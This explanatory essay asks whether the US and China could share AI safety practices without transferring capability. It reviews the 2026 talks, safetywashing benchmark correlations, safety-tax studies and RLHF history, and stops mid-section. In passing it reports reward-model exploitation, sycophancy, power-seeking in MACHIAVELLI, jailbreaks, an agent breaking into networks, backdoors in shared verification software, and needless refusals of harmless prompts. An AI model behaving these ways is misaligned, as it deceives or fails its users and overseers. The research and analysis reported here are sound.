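# Whether AI safety work can be shared with a rival state without sharing AI capability

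## What would have to be kept apart

AI safety is research and practice aimed at keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Capability is what a system can do, such as how well it writes software or how long a task it can finish without help. States that compete over capability can still care about the safety of each other's systems, since an accident in one country may do damage in another. The United States and China are in that position, and in 2026 their governments began to talk about exchanging safety practices for their most advanced models. Whether they can do so without also exchanging capability depends on what they would share and what the recipient could do with it.

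### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Officials held a dedicated dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). A new round of talks began in Beijing in May 2026, where the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. If he is right, an exchange that eroded the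 lead would also weaken the American position in the talks.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in September and agreed on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two leaders also agreed on a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what a notice would contain. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but he also warned against illusions about the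 differences between the two countries.

The two presidents added little detail to this when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to the state-run Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, KJZZ reported in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

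The most concrete claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. It is unclear whether the SI Dialogue has met. The announcements from Shenzhen do not mention either side sharing a testing practice with the other. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

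Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The administration is restricting chips while offering to discuss testing, which makes sense only if testing practices are worth much less to a competitor than chips are. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the meeting expected a narrower result than Bessent did, with a mechanism for reporting incidents but no technological cooperation. One of them, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

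### What the safety work consists of

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Safety work on such a model includes several different activities, and sharing each one would reveal different information.

Alignment training adjusts a model's parameters so that it behaves as its developers intend. The most common form is preference training, in which people (or another model standing in for them) rate the model's outputs and the developer trains it towards those that score higher. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. An interpretability researcher asks why the model gave an answer, whereas a tester asks only whether the answer was right or dangerous.

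Evaluations are tests of AI models. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. In red-teaming, people attack a model to make it misbehave. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Governments care most about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. These depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools or extra training to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. A joint evaluation is one that two or more parties design, run or interpret together.

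Protocols are written procedures. Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and manage serious risks, and a Chinese government think tank has issued voluntary safety commitments that several leading Chinese companies signed. A common definition of an "AI incident" would also be a protocol, and the channel agreed in September will need one. Bucknall and colleagues add a further kind of work, verification, in which an outsider confirms a claim that a developer or a state has made, for example about how much computing power went into training a model. An evaluation, by contrast, may uncover something that nobody had claimed or known.

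Bessent's phrase "best practices for evaluating and testing" could cover almost any of the testing work. It might mean a promise that both countries will test models before release, or it might mean the actual test questions for biological weapons and the elicitation methods used with them.

### Transfer and disclosure

An exchange of safety work can be a capability transfer, a capability disclosure, or both. It is a transfer if it lets the recipient build more capable models than it otherwise would at that time. It is a disclosure if it shows the recipient how capable the sender's models are, whether or not it helps the recipient build anything.

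Even one sentence can transfer capability. Researchers found that the instruction "think step by step" markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks, and evaluators adopted it as an elicitation technique. As an example of why sharing such techniques is sensitive, Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now put the instruction in their reasoning models' system prompts. If a laboratory had privately given the instruction to a rival, the rival's models would have improved, but the rival would have learned nothing about how strong the laboratory's best model was.

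The incident channel could do the reverse, revealing what a model can do without helping the other country build one. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If American officials used the channel to report that an agent built on an American model had broken into a Chinese network, Chinese officials would learn something about that model's abilities. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

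Improving a rival's models and revealing the strength of one's own are separate effects of sharing, so a precaution against one may do nothing about the other. A laboratory can strip every score and model name from a method before sharing it, and the method will work just as well in the rival's hands. If it publishes a score but keeps the method secret, the score still reveals something about its models' strength. A leading state will hardly ever want its rival's models to improve, but it may sometimes want the rival to see its strength, or accept revealing it in return for seeing the rival's. The Open Skies Treaty was designed for limited disclosure. Its members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.

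The words "than it otherwise would" in the definition of transfer also matter, because much AI research is already public. US and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than those of any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Under this definition, a government transfers nothing when it shares research that the other side's scientists have already read or helped to write. An exchange needs care only if it would reveal knowledge that laboratories or governments still keep private, or deliver knowledge sooner than publication would.

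### Four risks, and two kinds of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks for a state that works with a rival on technical AI safety. One is that joint research might advance the global frontier, the best that any AI system can do, either because safety and capability go together in some systems or because someone finds another use for a safety advance. A state that would prefer to be the only beneficiary loses something even if its rival gains no more than it does. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this sort of danger may be a reason not to pursue a project even alone.

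Cooperation might also improve the rival's relative position, which worries the state that leads or is believed to lead. The rival could gain from the results of the research or from the knowledge and resources it picks up while taking part.

Cooperation could also expose secrets about strategic technology outside AI. To estimate how much harm an AI-driven cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which a foreign partner in the project would also gain. Verification carries a similar risk, because inspectors who enter a data centre to check a claim about its computing power may also see what security systems protect it.

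A hostile partner might exploit cooperation for sabotage or misuse. It could hide a backdoor in software that both sides build and later rely on, or use shared computers for harmful purposes. If the software is used to verify an agreement, the backdoor might let a state appear to comply when it isn't.

Advancing the frontier and advancing the rival, two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues list, are both forms of capability transfer. Capability disclosure is not on the list, and in one place they treat it as closer to a safeguard, because rivals that shared computing infrastructure could more easily detect each other's progress towards a decisive capability. They do not claim that the list is complete. They base their judgements on the nature of the work and on historical precedent, without measuring how much any exchange would give away. The areas they assess are verification,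 protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations, which leaves out alignment training and interpretability.

They also distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. Their example is the ministerial statement that 27 countries and the European Union signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, which reaffirmed a common intent but set up no joint effort to act on it. Collaboration means that the parties pursue a shared goal jointly, and their example is the test that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together on a model before its release.

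By these definitions, the understanding about humans in military decisions is coordination, since each army would carry it out alone. The exchange of testing practices is harder to classify. Two governments could swap documents without doing any joint work, yet the documents might reveal more than a year of cautious joint work would. Coordination prevents a backdoor in jointly built software, but it offers much less protection against transfer, which depends on what the documents contain.

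### A lock, or part of the engine

Those who favour exchange can argue that safety is a public good that can be separated from capability. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and people benefit whether or not they paid for it. A rival with better safeguards is less likely to have an accident that hurts everyone, so even a selfish leader gains by giving the safeguards away. The best precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised detonation without making a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough for American officials to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. They think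 that states might share some AI safety techniques on the same terms, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

The opposing claim is that nearly all safety work is dual-use, meaning here that whatever makes a model safer can also make it more capable. An engineer can describe a warhead's lock without describing the warhead, but alignment training changes the model itself. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a safety method that also improved performance. The field calls this side effect a capability externality. A rigorous test for a dangerous skill gives anyone who wants to build that skill a way to measure progress. Even a method that added nothing to a model's abilities could lead the rival to release the model sooner by removing the reason for holding it back.

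The last of these arguments uses a broader idea of capability than the others. A method that only makes a model fit for release gives its owner a commercial or military advantage, and a government may have good reason to withhold it, but the model can do no more than it could before. If "capability" covers everything that helps a competitor, the dual-use claim is true almost by definition, and the permissive action link would count as capability too, since a state that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons can keep more of them ready. If the word covers only what a model can do, the claim has to be tested for each method, and it could be true of preference training but false of an incident-reporting form.

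## How to tell a safety gain from a capability gain

To find out whether a safety method also makes models more capable, a developer can compare many models to see whether the safer ones are also more capable, or test a single model before and after applying the method. The first comparison is easy to run on published models. The second comes closer to showing what the method would do to a rival's models, which a government needs to know before sharing the method.

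The goal is differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a system's safety by more than they raise its other qualities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) contrasts AI with ordinary software, where engineers can readily tell a faster program from a more secure one. Safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. People prefer intelligent assistants, so a model trained to match people's preferences more closely may simply be more intelligent. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting this kind of capability gain as safety progress, and tests which of the field's safety benchmarks allow it.

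### A capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues first put the scores of m language models on b capability benchmarks into a matrix B, where Bᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j. The subjects of the twelve benchmarks included general knowledge, common sense, medicine, logic and mathematics. They analyzed two groups of models separately: 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 26 chat models, which their developers have trained further to follow instructions.

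Some benchmarks spread models out more widely than others, and a simple sum would give those benchmarks the most weight. The researchers therefore rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which a set of data points varies most. Here each model is a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, the points stretch out along a line, and a model's position on that line is a fair summary of its general ability. The unit vector along the line is the first principal component, PC₁, and the score is

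capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single score captured 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. The chat scores, which are meaningful only relative to one another, ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct.

Next the researchers scored the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model, and calculated

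capability correlation = corr(capability score, safety score), taken across the models.

They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. When n models have no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank 1 to 5 on capability, with 5 the strongest. If their safety ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, only the top two have changed places. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the safety ranks are instead 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, and ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. In that second group the more capable models are, weakly, the less safe ones. Ren and colleagues write these figures as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%.

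"Safetywashing" judges how high a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability is by comparing it with correlations between tests meant to measure the same thing. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The paper's capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability falls in that range is hard to distinguish from another capability test. The paper treats any correlation below 40% as low.

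They also repeated the calculation using the computing power used to train each model instead of its capability score, for the 21 chat models where they could find or estimate it. The results were mostly similar. On MT-Bench, for example, the correlation was 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with computing power.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

The table gives results for chat models. A positive figure means that more capable models tended to score as safer, and a negative figure means that they tended to score as less safe.

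| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Preference alignment | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervision of strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| Ethics | ETHICS (knowledge) | 82.2% |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (conduct) | −66.8% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
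| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37.3% |
| Calibration | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Robustness to altered or tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% |
| | TAP (automated) | −42.8% |
| | GCG (automated) | −28.4% |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
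| | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% |

In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations in a way that is meant to match human preferences. A laboratory could climb both rankings by training a bigger model without changing how it aligns it. Some of the best base models even outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. Training a bigger model could also raise scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of hard questions that researchers use in experiments on how to supervise a model whose work they cannot fully judge, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

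Whether more capable models score better on ethics depends on the test. They did better on ETHICS, which measures whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations. But they were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to give users the answer they seem to want. They also behaved worse in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a model can seek power or do harm, although scores there differed little from one model to the next. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of moral behaviour do not, but they warn against trusting that distinction without checking it on each benchmark.

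The three bias benchmarks in the table had low correlations. A second version of BBQ, in which the question contains enough information to answer it, had a correlation of 76.8%. That version is a reading test, which its designers included for comparison. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind has reported it as a safety metric.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, as when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains on 70% of those days. Two common measures of calibration differed in how closely they tracked models' accuracy on a general knowledge test. RMS calibration error barely tracked it, while the Brier score tracked it almost perfectly. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right at a given level of confidence. If two models are perfectly calibrated,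 but one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, their calibration errors are both zero and their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though both are perfectly calibrated.

Scores on older robustness tests, which alter text or collect examples that fooled earlier models, now rise with capability. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, had a weakly negative correlation with capability among chat models. The correlation was much more negative among base models, at −79.2% for human-written jailbreaks and −78.7% for the automated method TAP. A plausible reason for the difference is that chat models have had some training in refusing, which weakens the link between ability and harm, but the study did not test that.

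The strong negative figures for hazardous knowledge follow almost automatically from how WMDP is designed. It tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon, so a model that knows more about those subjects will answer more questions correctly.

Bias, calibration error and chat models' resistance to jailbreaks stayed roughly flat or worsened slightly as models grew more capable, while sycophancy and hazardous knowledge got clearly worse. About half of the benchmarks in the study rose with capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should leave that half to ordinary progress and work on problems that bigger models will still have. This distinction is also useful to a government considering whether to share safety work with a rival. A rival that keeps building bigger models will probably make them more truthful without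 outside help, but that will not make them more resistant to jailbreaks.

These results date from 2024 and cover open-weight model families of that period, such as Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 1.5, Mixtral and Falcon. The study left out closed models for technical reasons, but the researchers scored GPT-4o separately and found it clearly ahead of every open model in the sample. The correlations can also change over time. Ren and colleagues think that ANLI may once have measured something distinct from general ability but no longer does. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compares the safety of 32 newer models and finds that the three safest are all reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. Because it ranks the models by safety alone, it does not show whether the 2024 correlations still hold.

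### From many models to one method

A high correlation between models' safety and capability does not prove that safety methods add capability. The five models discussed earlier have safety and capability ranks that correlate at 0.9. If a new method added ten points to every model's safety score and left capability alone, the rankings would not change, so the correlation would still be 0.9. The same would be true of a method that added ten points to every capability score and left safety alone. A leading state could share the first method without losing anything, but it would want to keep the second.

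The correlation may also arise because developers with more money can both train larger models and pay for more safety work. Among base models, the capability score and training compute correlated at 96.5%, so budget may explain much of the apparent link between safety and capability.

A low correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a sample of 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce rank correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the 26 chat models are not unrelated, since eight of them are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes. The 28.5% correlation for bias is therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. A benchmark that returned random numbers would also have a correlation close to zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show a benchmark is any good.

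The twelve benchmarks in the capability score also don't test whether a model can write software or act on its own over many steps. A safety method could improve either ability without changing the score.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can hold the model fixed and compare safety methods on it. The Brier score, they note, may be a sound way to compare calibration techniques on one model even though it misleads across models. But they distrust the practice because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise their scores by whatever means are easiest, and the norm of holding the model fixed erodes. They say this happened to early image recognition benchmarks, which controlled for general performance until follow-up work dropped the control. They are concerned with which benchmarks the field should reward, so comparing across models makes sense for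 them, but a government deciding whether to hand over one particular method needs the fixed-model comparison.

### Before and after

That comparison takes four numbers, namely the model's capability and safety before the method and the same two afterwards. Write θ₀ for the model before, θ for the model after, C for its average score on capability tests and S for its average on safety tests. Then

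ΔC = C(θ) − C(θ₀) and ΔS = S(θ) − S(θ₀)

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the change in reasoning ability in this way and then convert it into a tax, which is the drop in reasoning that safety training causes:

tax = max(C(θ₀) − C(θ), 0)

The tax counts only capability losses, which suits a developer who wants to know how much capability a safety method removes. But it misses capability gains, which matter most for sharing. The tax is zero whether a method adds five points of reasoning ability or none. Detecting a capability transfer therefore requires keeping the sign of ΔC, the change in capability.

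Measured this way, safety training can greatly reduce capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 safety examples. They tested it on three sets of difficult mathematics and science questions and on 1,000 harmful requests. Before the training, it averaged 63.4% on the reasoning questions and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of the requests. One set of safety examples, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed line of thought and a flat refusal. After training on it, the model gave harmful answers only 0.8% of the time, but its reasoning score fell to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary chat model from which s1.1-32B was developed. The other set, SafeChain, has long chains of thought. Training on it lowered the reasoning score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the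 requests.

The loss of capability also varied with the model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, SafeChain lowered the score of s1.1-32B by 7.1 points, that of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs by 1.0, and that of a third reasoning model, LIMO, by 8.1. It didn't make LIMO safer, since harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A state that tests a safety method on its own models will therefore get only a rough idea of what the method would do to a rival's.

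Huang and colleagues also measured how a capability method affects safety. The reasoning training that turned the chat model into s1.1-32B raised its reasoning average from 40.8% to 63.4% and its rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Yet the three safest models in the Huawei comparison are reasoning models, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* takes this as evidence that reasoning helps safety. Both findings can be right, because the developers of those three models may also have done a great deal of safety training, and a ranking of finished models cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of reasoning.

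How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends heavily on how the training is done. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the loss came from training a model on text that a different model had written. They had the model being trained first rewrite each safety example in its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or drifted into commentary. Before safety training, a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 averaged 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples changed those scores to 18.5% and 99.5%, while training on the rewritten examples changed them to 48.7% and 96.3%. On another safety dataset, STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points of reasoning, so a mismatch in style is probably not the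 whole explanation.

Sun and colleagues change the training itself. At each step they compute two gradients, g_s and g_r, the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters for better safety and for better reasoning. If these point against each other, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning and leaves the rest. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 while general ability went from 65.5 to 64.8. They also applied the method to DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, whose score on a general knowledge test slipped from 86.6 to 85.3.

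The averages nearly support the claim that this method effectively eliminates the safety tax, the loss of general ability caused by safety training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, though, the score on one programming benchmark dropped from 39.8 to 33.7. The averages also leave out refusals of harmless requests. On prompts that look dangerous but aren't, the untreated model refused 4.7% of the time, and the version whose safety scores match the headline results refused 47.7%. Further training against needless refusals brought that down to 22.3%, which is still a real loss for users. The method also trains on mathematics and programming problems alongside the safety data, so the scores after training reflect some ordinary capability training. In two of the smaller models, general ability rose slightly, from 45.9 to 47.4 and from 73.4 to 73.8. A recipient of the full recipe would get that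 capability training along with the safety training.

Losses occur outside reasoning too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models reduced these losses more than the other remedies they tried, but did not eliminate them. Since RLHF also made models far more useful to users, whether ΔC is positive or negative can depend on which abilities the testers measure.

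Whether a technique counts as a capability gain also depends on the baseline. Training on Xie and colleagues' rewritten DirectRefusal data lowered reasoning scores by 9.1 points compared with the untreated model, but the scores were 30.2 points higher than after training on the same data without the rewriting. The right baseline for judging a capability transfer is what the recipient would have done on its own. The rewriting method would give much better reasoners to a rival that already planned to train its models to refuse using plain data, but weaker ones to a rival that had planned no refusal training. So a technique for lowering the alignment tax can transfer capability even if it never makes a model more capable than it was before alignment. Here there is no secret to protect, because both of these 2026 teams work largely at Chinese universities and companies and have published their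 methods.

### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of why the tax varies so much from one ability to another. It rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. Let safety be one direction, v, and some capability another, c, with an angle α between them. Alignment training pushes the activations by some limited distance B. The part of the push that lies along v is the safety gain ΔS, and the part that lies along c is the change in capability ΔC. The largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is then

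ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the safety and capability directions are at right angles, a developer can train entirely towards safety without changing capability. Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the projection of the safety direction v onto the space spanned by the capability directions. For a single capability, this is cos² α, where α is the angle between the two directions. The most safety that training can add without reducing capability is B√(1 − τ). With τ = 0.1, that is about 95% of what it could add if capability did not matter.

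At α = 0 the equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although Young describes this as the case where the trade-off is unavoidable. Gaining safety reduces capability only when the angle is greater than 90°. Because τ is a square, it doesn't show which side of 90° the angle is on, and it is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. A push of length B straight towards safety changes capability by B cos α, which is a gain of half of B at 60° and a loss of half of B at 120°. A state that shared a method at 60° would therefore improve its rival's models, while sharing one at 120° would weaken them. Young does allow for improvements in capability that also add to safety, and calls this a "negative tax".

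The theory also predicts how the tax should change as models grow:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

Here d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. A small model must fit many unrelated features into few dimensions, so some of them overlap with safety by accident. R(d) is the part of the tax that comes from these overlaps, and it shrinks as d grows, provided that the number of such features does not grow just as fast. The other part, τ₀, does not depend on the model's size, because it arises when the same skill serves both good and bad purposes. Young's examples are advanced chemistry and persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The tax on preserving arithmetic and translation, by contrast, should shrink with scale. If this is right, a laboratory that tests a safety method on a small model will overestimate the tax on a rival's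 much larger one.

Young ran no experiments. The theory fits some earlier results, such as a method by Niu and colleagues that lowered performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding, but Young concedes that any theory with an adjustable overlap would fit them too. Young also cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that reasoning declines more than other abilities, although their main comparison used only reasoning tests. The theory describes small changes to a model and average behaviour, so it does not cover deliberate attacks, and it assumes that developers have found the right safety direction.

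Laboratories could test this by locating the safety and capability directions inside a model before any alignment training, predicting which abilities would decline most, then doing the training and comparing the results with the predictions. If the predictions held, a developer could estimate ΔC for a safety method without paying for a full training run. A government could have this done for its own country's models, but for a rival's models only if the rival had published the parameters, as DeepSeek did with R1.

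## How preference training made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety method that also improved performance, and its developers published before-and-after comparisons that show which scores rose and which fell. They devised the method because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer who writes a formula for the reward based on the robot's sensor readings will probably get it slightly wrong, and the robot may then earn a high reward without making what anyone wanted.

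### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the formula with a second neural network that learned to predict human choices. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked better. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. The network gives each clip a reward r and turns two rewards into a predicted probability:

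P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The probability that a person chooses A is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the program learns to earn the reward the network predicts, and people keep comparing its latest attempts.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. At Enduro, a racing game, it did better than a standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips in less than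 an hour, using 900 comparisons. This was a new ability, since the robot could not do a backflip before and nobody had a formula for it.

People had to keep giving feedback while the program learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

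Language models have a similar gap between what they learn to do and what people want. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it listed more story ideas, a reasonable guess at how such a page would continue. To get a story, a user had to write a prompt that a story would naturally follow.

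In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three steps to do what the user asked. They called the result InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's own customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer.
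3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts without any human involvement. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model in the second step learns by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all comparisons

where x is the prompt, y₁ the answer that the contractor preferred, y₂ the other answer, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This is the 2017 formula applied to text. The loss is small when the reward model gives the preferred answer a much higher score.

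In the third step, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model from the first step gave it. The middle term penalizes the model for moving away from that earlier model. If training makes an answer ten times more likely, the penalty for producing it is 2.3β. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the last term, z is ordinary text from GPT-3's original training, and the term rewards the model for still predicting it well.

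The penalty is needed because a reward model only imitates human judgement, and a program trained hard enough to raise its score will exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts how an OpenAI model trained with a reward for positive sentiment settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject and described one in reply to every prompt.

People preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When a task required the model to rely only on text that the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's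 original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' purposes, aligning existing models was a better investment than building bigger ones.

Without the final term in the objective (γ = 0), InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French to English, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. Adding the term reduced the declines on every test and raised sentence completion above GPT-3's level, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the drift penalty β did not work as well.

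### Why size changed the result

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested how the alignment tax varied with scale by training models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers had open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the researchers could train against it.

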